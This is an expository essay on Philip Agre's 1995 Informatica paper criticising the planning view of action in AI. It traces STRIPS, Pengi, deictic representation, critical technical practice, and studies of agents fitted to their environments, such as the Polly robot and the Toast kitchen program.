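# Philip Agre's "Computation and Embodied Agency" (1995)

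## The essay and the planning view it questioned

"Computation and Embodied Agency" is an essay by the American artificial intelligence (AI) researcher Philip Agre, published in November 1995 in *Informatica*, a computing journal from Ljubljana (volume 19, number 4, pages 527 to 535). Its subject is action, or how an agent (a person, an animal or a robot) gets things done in its surroundings. AI researchers had mostly understood action as planning, in which the agent searches for a sequence of steps from the present state to its goal and then carries out the sequence. Agre traced this idea to an older picture of the mind as a container, with perceptions going in and actions coming out. He thought this picture had made it hard to think clearly about action, and he contrasted it with four recent studies of how agents and their surroundings suit one another. Agre ends by proposing a "critical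 cognitive science", in which researchers would keep using computational methods to study people while examining the assumptions that come with those methods.

### Publication and author

The essay is part of a special issue subtitled "Were Dreyfus and Winograd right?" Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at Berkeley, and Terry Winograd, a computer scientist, had argued for years against the dominant style of AI, and many in the field had attacked them for it. The guest editors, Gams, Paprzycki and Wu (1995), in *Mind <> Computer*, wanted to reassess "strong AI", roughly the thesis that a suitably programmed computer would have a mind. They opened the issue with a paper by Dreyfus and his brother Stuart and another by Winograd, and concluded that these critics had been right all along and the attacks on them unjustified.

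The editors had invited Agre's paper, but they sent it to referees like any other. The journal received it on 26 October 1994, Agre revised it in September 1995, and the journal accepted it on 30 October 1995. The editors put it under "New Approaches", which suits it, because Agre does not take up their question of whether a computer could have a mind. He cites neither Dreyfus nor Winograd.

A paper by Agre with the same title appears in the book that grew out of the issue, Gams, Paprzycki and Wu (1997), *Mind Versus Computer, Were Dreyfus and Winograd Right?*, from IOS Press. For the book, the editors dropped three papers, added two and invited all the authors to modify their work. Winograd contributed a preface that helps explain the dispute. He thinks there is no objective answer to whether a machine "really" understands. He and Dreyfus had made the practical claim that programmers following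 the traditional symbolic approach would not get a computer to use language as people normally do, and he accepts that a working machine could prove them wrong.

Agre came to these questions from within AI. Agre (1997) recalls starting in mathematics and moving into computing partly because it helped pay his school bills. He did research in MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and received his doctorate from MIT in 1988. He opened his thesis, *The Dynamic Structure of Everyday Life* (Agre, 1988), by complaining that theorists had explained organised activity by program-like plans and treated contingency and improvisation as marginal. By 1995 he had left computing for a post in the Department of Communication at the University of California, San Diego. He says he left because he had said everything he had to say through computer programs.

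### The case for planning

The planning view had serious arguments behind it. The best statement of its foundations is *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, the lecture that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon of Carnegie-Mellon University, two of the founders of AI, gave on receiving the 1975 Turing Award. They described a physical symbol system, which holds symbols joined into larger expressions. The symbols are physical patterns, and the system has processes that create, modify, copy and destroy the expressions. An expression designates an object if the system, given the expression, can affect the object or behave in a way that depends on it. The system can also interpret an expression that designates one of its own processes, meaning that it can carry out that process. Any general-purpose computer comes close to meeting this definition.

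Their hypothesis was that such a system has the "necessary and sufficient means" to behave with general intelligence. By "necessary" they meant that anything with general intelligence will prove, on analysis, to be a symbol system. By "sufficient" they meant that any symbol system of adequate size could, with further organisation, show general intelligence. Their standard for general intelligence was the range of intelligent action found in human beings.

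They presented this as an empirical claim that could turn out false. Their evidence for sufficiency was two decades of programs that played games, solved puzzles, scheduled work and interpreted scenes. Their evidence for necessity came from psychology, where researchers recorded people thinking aloud over a problem and then wrote programs to reproduce the steps. Many of the mechanisms in their own General Problem Solver, a program of about 1957, came from such records. They also argued that no rival theory was specific enough to compete, but this argument is weaker. The rivals they considered were behaviourism and Gestalt psychology. In the paper that opens the *Informatica* issue, Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus describe another rival, which dates from the 1950s. Frank Rosenblatt tried to get intelligent behaviour out of networks of simulated neurons without first writing down a symbolic account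 of the task.

Newell and Simon held that a symbol system decides what to do by searching. On their account, having a problem means having a test for a solution and a generator of candidates. A chess player has an excellent test, since checkmate is easy to recognise, but no known generator produces only winning strategies. So the player has to generate possible moves, look at what might follow and choose. The player searches a problem space, which is a set of possible situations together with the moves that turn one into another. If each situation offers *B* moves and the player looks *D* moves ahead, the number of branches grows as *B* to the power *D*.

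Because of this growth, Newell and Simon did not equate intelligence with the amount of searching. Chess programs of the time sometimes grew trees of a million branches, while grandmasters seldom explored more than a hundred. The grandmasters' skill lay in which branches they ignored. Newell and Simon built one general way to be selective, means-ends analysis, into their General Problem Solver. This method compares the present situation with the goal, picks out a difference, and looks for a move that reduces it.

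Chess and theorem proving fit this scheme almost perfectly. A full description of a chess position includes everything that matters to the game, the rules fix what each move does, and the pieces stay where they are while the player thinks. In a proof, the situation consists of the axioms and the statements already derived, and the moves are the rules of inference. In both cases, it hardly matters whether the moves are made on paper or in the head. Agre did not dispute this, and in *Lifeworld Analysis* (1997) he and Horswill called the search model clearly a good one for tasks whose objects are purely formal. Newell and Simon admitted that programs involving complicated perception, including robots that had to manoeuvre in real space and time, had not come near human performance.

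The meaning of "planning" changed as AI moved from solving problems to acting in the world. In early AI, planning meant shortening a search by first solving a simplified version of the problem, then using that solution as a guide to the full one. Nils Nilsson, in his foreword to Allen, Hendler and Tate (1990), *Readings in Planning*, recalls that around 1970 he and his colleagues at the Stanford Research Institute began to use "plan" in its everyday sense of a detailed programme of action. His argument for planning in this sense is simple, and I think most readers would find it hard to dismiss.

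An agent that can predict the consequences of an action can learn about them without having to suffer them. Nilsson observed that human beings do this, and a machine as capable as a human being would presumably have to do it too.

### One egg, one whisk, one pan

Nilsson and his colleague Richard Fikes gave planning the form that many later researchers adopted. In *STRIPS* (1970), they described a problem solver for a robot that moved about and pushed boxes. The program represents the state of the robot's surroundings as a set of logical statements, called a world model. Each action has preconditions that must hold before the robot can perform it. It also has a "delete list" of statements that the action makes false or doubtful, and an "add list" of statements that it makes true.

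A cooking task can be described in the same form. Suppose the egg is whole, the whisk is clean and the pan is cold, and the goal is to beat the egg and then cook it. Five actions are available.

| Action | Preconditions | Delete | Add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break the egg | egg whole | egg whole | egg broken |
| Beat the egg | egg broken, whisk clean | egg broken, whisk clean | egg beaten, whisk dirty |
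| Heat the pan | pan cold | pan cold | pan hot |
| Cook the egg | egg beaten, pan hot | egg beaten | egg cooked |
| Wash the whisk | whisk dirty | whisk dirty | whisk clean |

The egg has four possible conditions and the whisk and pan have two each, which makes sixteen combinations. Only ten of them can arise from this starting point (the whisk cannot be dirty while the egg is whole, for instance). A blind search tries every action that the preconditions allow, first from the starting state and then from each state it reaches. It reaches a cooked egg after four steps, but it also tries actions such as washing the whisk when the egg is beaten and the pan is still cold.

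Means-ends analysis wastes less effort. The goal is a cooked egg and the model contains none, so the program looks for an action that adds one. Cooking does, but it requires a beaten egg and a hot pan. Beating requires a broken egg and a clean whisk. The whisk is already clean, so the program never considers washing and only adds a step to break the egg. It adds another step to heat the pan. The resulting plan is to break the egg, beat it, heat the pan and cook, although the heating could come at any point before the cooking.

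The table does not state that heating the pan leaves the egg unchanged. An earlier system by Cordell Green needed a separate axiom for every such non-effect, which is one form of what AI researchers call the frame problem. Nilsson and Fikes avoided this by assuming that an action changes only what its description mentions. They also carefully distinguished the operator, which changes the model while the program is planning, from the routine that later moves the robot, so the real pan stays cold throughout the search just described.

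With ten eggs instead of one, and still a single whisk and pan, the sixteen combinations become more than four million, so a planner needs good guidance even in a modest kitchen. Its model must also be correct at the start, each routine must work exactly as described, and nobody else can move the whisk in the meantime. The rules of chess guarantee equivalent conditions, but a kitchen has no such rules, and much of Agre's criticism concerns what theorists assumed without them. Nilsson recognized part of the difficulty. He granted that an agent must sometimes act before it has time to plan, and he considered combining planning with quicker, built-in responses a frontier problem.

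### Agre's programme

In the *Informatica* essay, Agre argues instead that researchers should use "principled characterizations of interactions between agents and their environments" to guide both the explanation of existing agents and the design of new ones. He had published a nearly identical sentence that January in Agre (1995), *Computational Research on Interaction and Agency*, his introduction to a double volume of the journal *Artificial Intelligence* that he edited with Stanley Rosenschein. The volume's seventeen papers used very different technical designs, but Agre thought they shared a method. He did not present interaction itself as a new theme; Simon had remarked long before that a simple ant can have complex dealings with a complicated beach.

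Agre uses "interactions" to mean activities that take place in the material world. The agent may have internal mental processes that help shape the activity, but the researcher sets out to describe the activity itself. This definition leaves room for planning. A robot that runs STRIPS also interacts with its boxes, and a researcher could study how well its plans suit the rooms it works in.

Agre uses the word "agents" for people, animals and robots so that researchers with different aims can learn from each other's work. An idea about human conversation, for example, might help someone think more clearly about a very different kind of interaction. Agre says he does not mean to equate people with animals or robots.

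Environments have physical and social aspects, though the research that Agre surveys keeps mostly to simplified versions of the physical world. Agre and Horswill later defined an environment more fully as the fairly stable set of circumstances around a particular individual. It perhaps starts at the skin, and it has no definite outer edge, since a distant event can affect someone by telephone. Newell and Simon's phrase "task environment" had come to mean something much narrower, the formal structure of the choices and outcomes in a search. In the egg example, that structure would consist of the sixteen combinations and the actions that connect them. It would leave out the drawer where the whisk belongs and the habit of washing it after breakfast.

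A "principled" description, in Agre's sense, can be mathematical or informal, as long as it rests on the intellectual discipline of some field of research. The guidance it gives can be anything from a conclusive argument to a rule of thumb. Agre is stricter about point of view, and wants researchers to keep the theorist's "aerial view" of an activity separate from the agent's more limited "ground view". The table of kitchen actions presents the theorist's view. A cook who is facing away from the stove may not know whether the pan is hot.

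## Agre's criticism of planning, and the book that extends it

Agre wanted to know why AI researchers had so often lost sight of the difference between the theorist's view and the agent's. He gives a historical explanation in the issue edited by Gams and colleagues. Research communities inherit ideas along with their tools and vocabulary, and an idea that nobody remembers inheriting can still limit the questions people ask. Agre thought this was a risk in any technical field, but especially in AI, which took its subject, "the mind", from a very old philosophical tradition.

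### The mind as a container

In Agre's account, AI inherited a picture of the mind as a container, with thinking as whatever happens inside it. A computer has an inside too, and the founding premise of AI was that computations inside a machine could model thoughts inside a person. A researcher who accepts this picture has decided in advance that the process inside the head is what needs explaining, and treats the person's surroundings, such as a kitchen or a street, as little more than a source of inputs.

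Agre could see why the founders had found it natural to picture the mind as a container. The computers of the 1950s had only crude means of interacting with their surroundings, and the psychology of the day also encouraged the picture. Behaviourists, who explained conduct as responses to stimuli, were arguing with mentalists over whether a scientist could posit mechanisms between the stimulus and the response. Neither side questioned the division into stimulus and response, so both kept the idea of the mind as a container.

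Herbert Simon had once worked with a different picture. His first major book, *Administrative Behavior*, described how an organisation makes up for what its members cannot do or know. Stable job descriptions and the division of labour compensate for limited abilities. Channels of communication bring people information they could not gather alone. A hierarchy gives each person a manageable goal and still coordinates the whole. Agre describes the jagged edges of what individuals can do as meeting a world with a complementary shape. Agre thought the theory probably underestimated people's agency, but it did at least describe the surroundings that made their decisions workable.

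Very little of this survived in Simon's work with Allen Newell. Agre finds one remnant in that work: people still get their goals from their superiors, who are now the psychologists running the experiment. By *Human Problem Solving* (1972), Simon and Newell had reduced the surroundings to the formal "environment" of a search.

Newell and Simon's approach has some justification. Simon's example of the ant on the beach appeared in print before *Human Problem Solving*, so he had not forgotten that surroundings matter. In a chapter about his attempts to reform AI, Agre (1997) himself gives a practical reason for choosing puzzles and proofs. Computer vision and robotics were in a poor state, and formal tasks let researchers start studying thinking without waiting for those fields to improve. Agre objects that researchers later applied assumptions from these tasks to physical activity, where the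 assumptions no longer held.

### Two ideas of a plan

AI researchers learned to talk about plans from *Plans and the Structure of Behavior* (1960), by the psychologists George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram. They defined a Plan as "any hierarchical process in the organism" that can control the order of a sequence of operations. A Plan for the morning might contain a Plan for breakfast, which contains a Plan for the eggs, and so on down to something like single muscle movements. They were "reasonably confident" that a Plan was essentially the same as a computer program.

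Agre complains that they used the word "Plan" for two different things. Sometimes a Plan is a recipe that a person retrieves from memory and carries out as a single choice, and a person's habits form a library of such recipes. At other times they describe *the* Plan, one large structure that a person is always assembling from smaller pieces. Parts of it may be sketchy, as long as each part is complete when the time comes to act on it.

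The recipe explains why behaviour has a regular structure, since the behaviour copies the recipe, but not how anyone copes when the whisk turns out to be dirty. The running assembly leaves room for coping but doesn't make clear why the result should look so orderly. Agre had made this argument earlier, in his contribution to *Execution-time Response* (1990), a set of panel statements by Hammond, Agre and colleagues. There he allowed that the two accounts might be compatible in some complicated combination, but denied that they could explain both the structure and the flexibility at once.

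Other members of the panel were already trying such combinations. Richard Alterman described a planner that retrieves a known routine and adapts it while acting, as he had done on his first New York subway ride by drawing on his knowledge of the San Francisco Bay Area's trains. James Firby's system began with a sketchy list of tasks and chose the method for each one during execution. These designs suggest that the two ideas were closer than Agre made them sound, but they also support his complaint that the original theory had left the problem unsolved.

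According to Agre, AI research after 1960 put most of its effort into single Plans and neglected the improvised assembly of the larger one. In his longer history, *Computation and Human Experience*, Agre (1997) adds that Miller, Galanter and Pribram had offered no detailed theory of how people make new Plans. AI researchers shifted their emphasis to that problem, and then mostly assumed that carrying out a plan was as simple as running a program. In the mid-1980s several groups built "situated" or "reactive" systems that decided what to do as they went along. Agre thought they had in effect reinvented the neglected half of the 1960 theory.

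### Whose plan, whose model?

Miller, Galanter and Pribram claimed that behaviour has a structure, and that it has this structure because a Plan with the same structure caused it. Agre wants to keep these claims separate. Anyone can check the first by watching a person make breakfast, but the second is about what goes on inside the person and does not follow from the first.

Two cooks in the kitchen described earlier each start with a whole egg, a clean whisk and a cold pan. The first has memorised a list: break the egg, beat it, heat the pan, cook. The second has memorised some habits but no order. She breaks an egg if it is whole and beats it if it is broken and the whisk is clean. Once the egg is beaten, she heats the pan if it is cold and cooks the egg if the pan is hot. Both cooks do the same four things in the same order, and a theorist watching them on film could not tell which one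 had the list. The second cook's order comes partly from her habits and partly from the fact that an egg has to be broken before it can be beaten.

The theorist would have to change something to tell the cooks apart. Suppose a housemate has already broken the egg into a bowl. The second cook picks up the whisk, but the first, if she only follows her list, tries to break the egg again.

A defender of planning might answer that the second cook's habits are themselves a kind of plan, a reply Agre had often met. He observes that researchers used "planning" as a technical term for a specific family of algorithms, but when they talked about people, it could cover any orderly behaviour. Someone who doubted the algorithms therefore seemed to be denying that any coherent process lay behind what people do. If "planning" includes the second cook's habits, then orderly behaviour comes from plans by definition,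 which gives no support to a program such as STRIPS. The example doesn't show that people lack plans, either. Agre says only that the order in behaviour may arise from repeated dealings between agents and their environments, and that the agents may or may not use plans.

Agre finds the same confusion in the term "world model". The programmer, who could see everything, often gave the program a correct, complete and current model of its surroundings. A real agent has to piece its model together from things it perceived at different places and times, often without knowing exactly where it is. The word "situation" was similarly ambiguous. It could mean the entire state of the world at a given moment, or only what the agent knew or perceived of it. Agre accepts that some agents may have full world models and that some robots might benefit from them, but he thinks researchers should have to argue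 for this in each case.

*Writing and Representation* (Agre, 1988), a working paper from Agre's last year at MIT, has a good example of what the agent's side is like. Agre recounts driving to a friend's house with printed directions that told him to take the middle branch of a "three-way fork on the right". He could find only two roads, so he decided that a large driveway must be the third. The road he now counted as the middle one soon split into Lower Big Tree Road and Upper Big Tree Road. He did not see the large hand-painted sign marking the split because he was already looking for a house on the left. He went down the lower road and found a white Honda parked outside a house, as the directions had promised. It was the wrong house, and the Honda made him reluctant to believe that he had gone astray.

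The route would have been obvious on a map, and Agre had a fairly good plan, but he still had to work out at each point what the plan's words referred to. He complained that AI theories of representation left this work out: "Simply positing a correspondence between 'John' and John is no help at all."

### Critical cognitive science

Agre meant his closing proposal, a critical cognitive science, mainly for the study of human beings, though he thought that the approach might also suit work on robots or insects. He lists six activities, which in plain words are these:

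1. Treat computational ideas as ideas with a past, and find out which theories and institutions they came from.
2. Study the language of computational research, including its metaphors and the stories researchers tell with it.
3. Use engineering methods as tools, without letting them bring a whole philosophy in with them.
4. Welcome technical dead ends, because they may be symptoms of a conflict among the underlying ideas.
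5. Ask what a technical idea takes for granted about people and their lives.
6. Talk with many other fields, and give non-technical colleagues the same standing as technical ones.

Agre's history of the word "plan" is a typical example of this kind of work, and he did not exempt his own side from it. He thought it unlikely, though conceivable, that the new research on interaction had stumbled on the best possible concepts, and he did not want a rigid new framework to replace the old one. He called the studies he reviewed "simple, inevitably flawed starting points". Other fields had subtler ideas about interaction than anyone yet knew how to program. Computing could test these ideas in practice, because people who try to build something regularly run into questions that a description has passed over.

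### The argument at book length

*Computation and Human Experience* (Cambridge University Press, 1997) criticizes the same view as the essay but makes a broader argument. Agre wants AI to shift its focus from cognition, by which he means abstract processes in the head, to activity, or "concrete undertakings in the world". He calls the picture of the mind as a container "mentalism" and his alternative "interactionism".

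Agre contrasts the two views on three questions. On the planning view, activity is orderly because people construct and execute plans. They can leave little to chance because the world is full of difficulties that a rational agent must try to foresee. On Agre's view, order emerges from people's dealings with their surroundings, and people continually decide afresh what to do. They can do this because the world is "fundamentally benign". Custom and experience have shaped it so that people who stay alert seldom need to worry about a problem without a specific reason.

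Agre argues that everyday life can be both improvised and routine, because a person who decides afresh each morning what to do, in a kitchen that has hardly changed overnight, will do much the same as the day before. He accepts that people make plans, but he treats a plan as one resource among several for deciding what to do now, a view he takes from the anthropologist Lucy Suchman.

Agre offers limited evidence for his claim that the world is benign. He draws on anthropology and on the philosopher Martin Heidegger, who observed that we notice problems but not the background of daily life that goes smoothly. This would explain why planning seems so central to people who reflect on their lives. Agre admits that the argument is hard to evaluate and says that perhaps "we should treat it as a just-so story". His intuitions also came from notebooks he kept for a couple of years as a graduate student,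 in which he recorded episodes from his daily life, such as cutlery repeatedly sliding into the waste disposal unit while he washed the dishes. The notes gave him ideas for programs, but they cannot show how much of other people's lives is routine.

The book discusses technical dead ends at much greater length than the essay does. Agre writes in its preface that mistaken ideas about human nature "lead to recurring patterns of technical difficulty". A researcher should therefore treat a program as a kind of *reductio ad absurdum*, by adopting a set of assumptions, building something on them, and learning from how it fails.

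He applies this to his program RA, which moved toy blocks in a simulated world. RA reasoned through its situation again at every moment instead of constructing a plan and then executing it. It saved its lines of reasoning so that it could repeat familiar ones with little computation. Agre traced the difficulties it still had to the way its symbols were connected to the blocks. As is conventional in such simulations, each block had a name, "A" or "B", as if the agent's mental labels were printed on the blocks. RA therefore never had to find out which block was which. Although Agre had set out to build an alternative to planning, he had still given his agent the theorist's view.

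### Pengi and deictic representation

Agre's remedy was deictic representation, in which an agent represents a thing by the part it plays in what the agent is doing. A conventional planner with ten eggs names each one, from EGG-1 to EGG-10, and must keep track of which is which. A deictic cook needs only "the egg I am beating". Each egg fills this role in turn, and whatever the cook knows about beating applies to all of them. Anybody in the kitchen can see which egg fills the role, so it is not a private impression. Masís (2014), in *Making AI Philosophical Again*, repeats Agre's comparison with a thermometer. A thermometer in room 11 gives the temperature *here* rather than the temperature in room 11, because if someone carries it to room 23 it will give the temperature there.

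The best-known test of the idea was a program that played a video game. Agre and Chapman (1987) described the program in *Pengi* as carrying on "complex, apparently planful activity" without explicit models of the world. David Chapman, a fellow student of Agre's at MIT, was its main author. The game, Pengo, takes place in a maze of ice blocks. As Spector explains in *Situated Activity*, the player steers a penguin while bees chase it, and the bees kill it if they get close enough. Both the penguin and the bees can kick blocks to make them slide, and a sliding block crushes any bee in its path. The penguin can also kick the fence around the maze to stun any bee touching it, and then walk over the bee.

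Pengi worked in a repeating cycle and stored no sequence of moves. In each cycle, a simulated visual system tracked a few things on the screen by their roles, such as "the bee I am attacking" or "the bee on the other side of this ice cube next to me", and passed its findings to a network of logic gates. The network's outputs set the next move and directed where the visual system looked next. If the penguin stood beside a block with a bee in line behind it, the network's response was to kick. If the bee had wandered off by the next cycle, nothing filled that role, so the network produced some other move, with no plan to repair. Someone watching the penguin stalk a bee, line up a block and strike might well conclude that it had planned the attack.

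In *Penguins Can Make Cake*, Chapman concluded from work of this kind that plans and planning are "not necessary—or necessarily useful—in activity". Pengi shows that a mechanism without plans can produce behaviour that looks planned, which is the possibility that the two cooks illustrate. It is weaker evidence about people, who were not its subject, and critics soon questioned how far the method would extend beyond the game.

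Agre found a different fault in Pengi, which saw the whole maze from above, as a player of the game does, and had no body and so no real location within it. Anything on the screen might matter at any moment. Because the bees moved partly at random, the program could not rely on a stable world and could keep track of individual objects only by following them across the screen. This was a subtler form of RA's difficulty, and Agre concluded that Pengi was not the clear-cut alternative he and Chapman had hoped for. The hostile bees also made the game a poor test of his larger theory that people can improvise because their surroundings are benign and familiar.

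Masís has the more philosophical reservation that Agre, despite criticizing world models, never escaped the assumption that thinking requires representations. Agre would probably not have taken this as an objection, since he meant to keep the idea of representation and reform it.

The essay mentions Pengi only in passing and does not discuss deictic representation. The book explains how an agent without a plan could choose its next move, and it also follows the planning literature in detail from 1951 to STRIPS. The essay is stronger on agents' surroundings. Its examples come mostly from other researchers, whose agents operate in offices and kitchens, and Agre organises them around the mutual fit between agents and environments. The book discusses related projects mainly in its concluding chapter. The essay also sets out his programme in six short items, while the book takes fourteen chapters.

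### Critical technical practice

In the book and in the chapter on reforming AI, Agre calls his programme "critical technical practice", which he defines as technical work in which "critical reflection upon the practice is part of the practice itself". The six activities describe such work quite closely, but critical cognitive science is narrower because its purpose is to study people. An engineer with no interest in psychology could still take up a critical technical practice. Agre thought such an engineer might need one, since projects with purely technical aims also borrow ideas about human beings.

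Agre is franker in the chapter than in the essay about how hard it is to give other fields equal standing. He recalls that at first he could read philosophy and anthropology only as specifications for a machine. Later, he caused a good deal of ill will by urging Heidegger's ideas on his colleagues. They told him that if his alternative was better, he should write programs that outperformed theirs. He thought this was unfair, because they could describe any program he wrote in the old vocabulary and then declare it nothing new.

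He also applied the question about institutions to his own work. The Pengi paper was widely cited, and he believed this was partly because it happened to suit a shift in American military strategy towards autonomous battlefield robots. He wondered whether the same shift had influenced the work without his noticing, and said that he could not know.

By 1997 Agre had given up hope of starting again from scratch. He advises critics to work from inside a project, asking what practical trouble a mistaken idea ought to cause and then looking for that trouble in the technical work. If they find it, they can teach the people who built the system something. If they don't, he suggests asking why everyone has overlooked it, since vague language or a convenient notation can hide a difficulty. He leaves out the possibility that the trouble is absent because the idea was sound, so a critic could go on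 searching indefinitely. The method needs some point at which a working system counts in favour of the assumptions behind it.

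## Four studies of agents fitted to their surroundings

The four studies in Agre's essay each describe an agent whose surroundings make its task easier than it looks. Agre groups them under the term structural coupling, which he took from *The Tree of Knowledge* (1987) by the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela. The species in an ecosystem evolve together, each changing the conditions in which the others live, so their structures come to depend on one another. A moth's very long tongue, for example, is hard to explain from the moth's anatomy alone, but it makes sense once someone finds the deep flower that the moth feeds from.

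Agre suggests extending the idea to the customs by which people run their lives. He warns that reducing these customs to biological adaptation or survival would be a serious mistake and would turn AI into a kind of sociobiology, so he uses biology only as a helpful comparison. Natural selection explains how the moth and the flower came to fit each other, but Agre offers no comparable account of how culture "evolved" tools that make it simple to decide what to do next. The studies mostly describe a fit that already exists.

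Agre and Horswill distinguish an agent's embodiment from its embedding. Embodiment means that the agent has a body, with limited resources, one location and a partial view, so a cook can watch only one burner at a time. Embedding refers to the agent's lasting relations to the world, such as its habitual paths, its customs and its role among other agents. The cook's habit of keeping the whisk in a certain drawer is part of her embedding.

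They use the word "lifeworld" for an environment described by the customary activities in it. A cat and a person can share a kitchen but have different lifeworlds, since the space under a chair matters to them in different ways. In a hospital, nobody can see whether an instrument is sterile, so the staff rely on customs. They treat a tongue depressor as clean if it's in its paper wrapper and dirty if it's in the bin. They would keep washing their hands even if the hospital briefly had no patients.

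### A robot for a plain carpet

Horswill's *Analysis of Adaptation and Environment* explains how a robot called Polly gave simple tours of MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory with very little computation. To avoid obstacles, Polly had to turn towards whichever side had more free floor. Engineers often solve this problem with stereo vision, in which a program matches features, usually edges, between the pictures from two cameras and uses how far each feature shifts between them to calculate its distance. The matching takes a lot of computation. In this laboratory, there would also have been no features to match on the floor itself, because the carpet looked completely plain from a distance.

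Horswill's program for Polly uses the plain carpet to find obstacles. It starts at the bottom of each column of the camera image and moves up until it meets a pixel with visible texture, which it treats as the edge of an obstacle. A taller plain stretch means more open carpet in that direction, so Polly turns towards the tallest. A cheap personal computer of the time could do this fast enough to steer the robot.

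To explain why the method works, Horswill starts from the stereo system and replaces it piece by piece, stating what each replacement requires.

| Stereo system | Polly | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Exact distance | Any measure that grows with distance | The robot only needs to compare distances |
| Distance from two cameras | Height in the image | Obstacles rest on the floor |
| General obstacle detector | Texture detector | The floor is plain and the obstacles are not |

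A patterned carpet would violate only the condition in the last row, so an engineer could replace the texture detector with a colour detector and keep the rest. The stereo system also has hidden conditions. It has to treat any region without features as flat, so it could miss a cliff edge in a plain surface.

Horswill calls the set of environments in which an agent works its *habitat*. If the general design has the habitat *H*, and the replacements require the conditions *C*₁ to *C*ₙ, then the specialised design works at least in *H* ∩ *C*₁ ∩ … ∩ *C*ₙ, the environments in *H* that meet all the conditions. Agre orders the possible designs from the most general at the top to the most specialised at the bottom. One design stands above another if it "works correctly in a broader range of environments". Some pairs can't be ranked because neither design works everywhere the other does. For example,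 a texture detector fails on a patterned carpet, and a colour detector fails if the furniture matches the carpet. When researchers discover a new regularity in a particular environment, they can move down to a simpler design that still works there.

Agre's summary of the robot differs from Horswill's manuscript in its details. Agre describes a floor of uniformly coloured square tiles and a robot that combines a texture filter with distances from stereo matching. In the manuscript, the floor is carpeted and the filter makes stereo matching unnecessary. The manuscript's version suits Agre's argument better because it removes the step that takes the most computation.

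Polly's navigation was just as simple. The corridors formed a grid, four intersections by two, so at each intersection the robot compared its position with its destination's and turned north if the destination lay to the north, and likewise for the other directions. It did not plan a route, and it did not need to store its chosen direction because it was already facing that way. In a more complicated building, Horswill would have used a planner to choose the corridors and kept the simple method for following them.

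He mostly did this kind of analysis after a robot was working, because he rarely understood his sensors and surroundings well enough to design a robust robot on the first attempt. Agre agrees that the method is not a recipe for designing robots, but hopes that designers will build up a library of such cases and learn from them.

### Rows of tomatoes

Unlike Polly, people rearrange their surroundings while they work. Kirsh (1995) studied how in *The Intelligent Use of Space*, using videotapes of cooking, assembly and packing, everyday observations in places such as supermarkets, and experiments with the computer game Tetris. One cook in the videotapes was arranging an elaborate salad on an oval platter she had never used before. She wanted to spread the tomatoes, mushrooms and peppers evenly around the edge without running out of anything early. She laid the slices out in rows, one for each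 vegetable, and watched how much of each row remained, so she didn't have to count the slices or measure the platter. Rows suited her better than heaps because people judge length more reliably than area or volume.

Kirsh calls this "informationally jigging" the environment. A workshop jig holds a part in place to limit how it can move. An informational jig makes the right move easier to notice without limiting how the worker can move things. To tell the two apart, Kirsh imagines an oracle that instantly answers any question about what to do next. The cook would then have no use for her rows, but she would still have to slice the tomatoes.

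The order of a layout can also replace memory. A mechanic who lays an alternator's pieces in a line while taking it apart can reassemble it by picking up the next piece each time. If there are ten pieces and only one fits at each step, the line reduces the maximum number of tries from 55 (ten for the first step, nine for the second, and so on) to ten. Agre gives the same example with a bicycle, which he credits to an earlier paper he wrote with Chapman. The method works less well for complicated objects, because somebody can easily kick a long line out of order and a layout on the floor cannot always show both which piece comes next and where it goes.

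Kirsh does not think that anyone can meaningfully estimate how much computation these arrangements save, because people have their own shortcuts and nobody knows how much they would otherwise have worked out in their heads. His Tetris experiments come closest to a measurement. Players took 1 to 1.8 seconds to rotate a shape mentally, but only about 0.2 seconds to rotate it on the screen. They often rotated a shape soon after it appeared, and Kirsh suggests they did this to see how it would fit instead of having to imagine it.

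### Putting things back

Kristian Hammond, Timothy Converse and Joshua Grass looked at longer periods of time. They began with case-based systems, programs that deal with a new situation by recalling a similar one from the past. Such programs depend on situations repeating, and the three researchers wanted to know why they would. By Agre's account, they concluded that this is largely because people make them repeat. A cook who washes the whisk and puts it back in its drawer will start the next meal in much the same kitchen. Hammond and Converse had already argued in *Stabilizing Environments to Facilitate Planning and Activity* (1991) that agents can create and maintain the regularities they depend on, as well as discover them.

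Agre's account of routine depends on a kitchen that hardly changes overnight, and tidying up is one reason why it hardly changes.

Agre and Horswill give the example of a driver who keeps a flashlight in one place in the car, returns it after use and replaces the batteries. The driver then doesn't have to plan for a breakdown in the dark before every trip. The habit takes some effort, and on most trips it brings no benefit. Agre does not compare the effort such habits take with the effort they save.

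Agre points out that this study, like Kirsh's, classifies a wide range of examples and argues from what is plausible, but cannot prove that a particular agent will get every reminder it needs. He sees a trade-off, because a formal proof usually requires describing the agent and its world in simple, unrealistic terms. He and Horswill accepted that simplification in their own study.

### Toast, the breakfast cook

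Toast is a program that acts as a short-order cook in a simulated kitchen. Agre explains in his survey that it can decide what to do next with an "extremely simple mechanism" because its designers found useful structures in its world. The most important is the difference between materials and tools. Materials, such as eggs and bread, end up in the meal, and each kind goes through a series of states. An egg is fresh, then broken, then beaten, then cooked, and only one action moves it from each state to the next. Tools, such as forks and whisks, get dirty, but the cook can always wash them without disturbing anything else.

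At each tick of the simulated clock, Toast goes through these steps:

1. Choose a material that is already cooking.
2. Look up the action that will move it to its next state.
3. If the action requires tools, choose objects of the right types.
4. If the tools are ready, perform the action. If not, reset one of them.

Toast keeps no plan and no model of the kitchen. It works much like the cook described earlier who had learned some habits but no order.

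Agre and Horswill published a run in which Toast had to make an omelette, two pancakes and a slice of toast, set the table, and clean up. It added three eggs to the omelette batter, beat the batter, put a pan on a burner and started melting butter. While the butter melted, it put a slice of bread in the toaster. While the bread toasted, it put a knife on a plate, moved the plate to the table and added a fork and a spoon. When the toaster popped, it buttered the toast. By then the butter in the pan had melted, so it poured in the omelette batter. It then began the first pancake, and broke off twice to fold and flip the omelette. Toast interleaved these tasks without a schedule, by moving on to whatever it could usefully do next.

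Agre and Horswill also set out to prove that this method works. They describe an environment as a set of states and a set of actions, each of which turns one state into another. A *policy* gives an action for every state. It is the theorist's description of what the agent does, and the agent need not have any such list in its head. For a single material and a set of goal states *G*, the policy is:

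*p*(*s*) = do nothing, if *s* is in *G*; otherwise, take the one available action.

This policy cooks a fresh egg in three steps. It cannot rescue a burnt one, because the chain runs in only one direction. The cook must also always be able to do nothing without making matters worse, which Agre and Horswill admit is "not a trivial assumption". For example, a cooked egg will burn if the cook leaves it in a hot pan.

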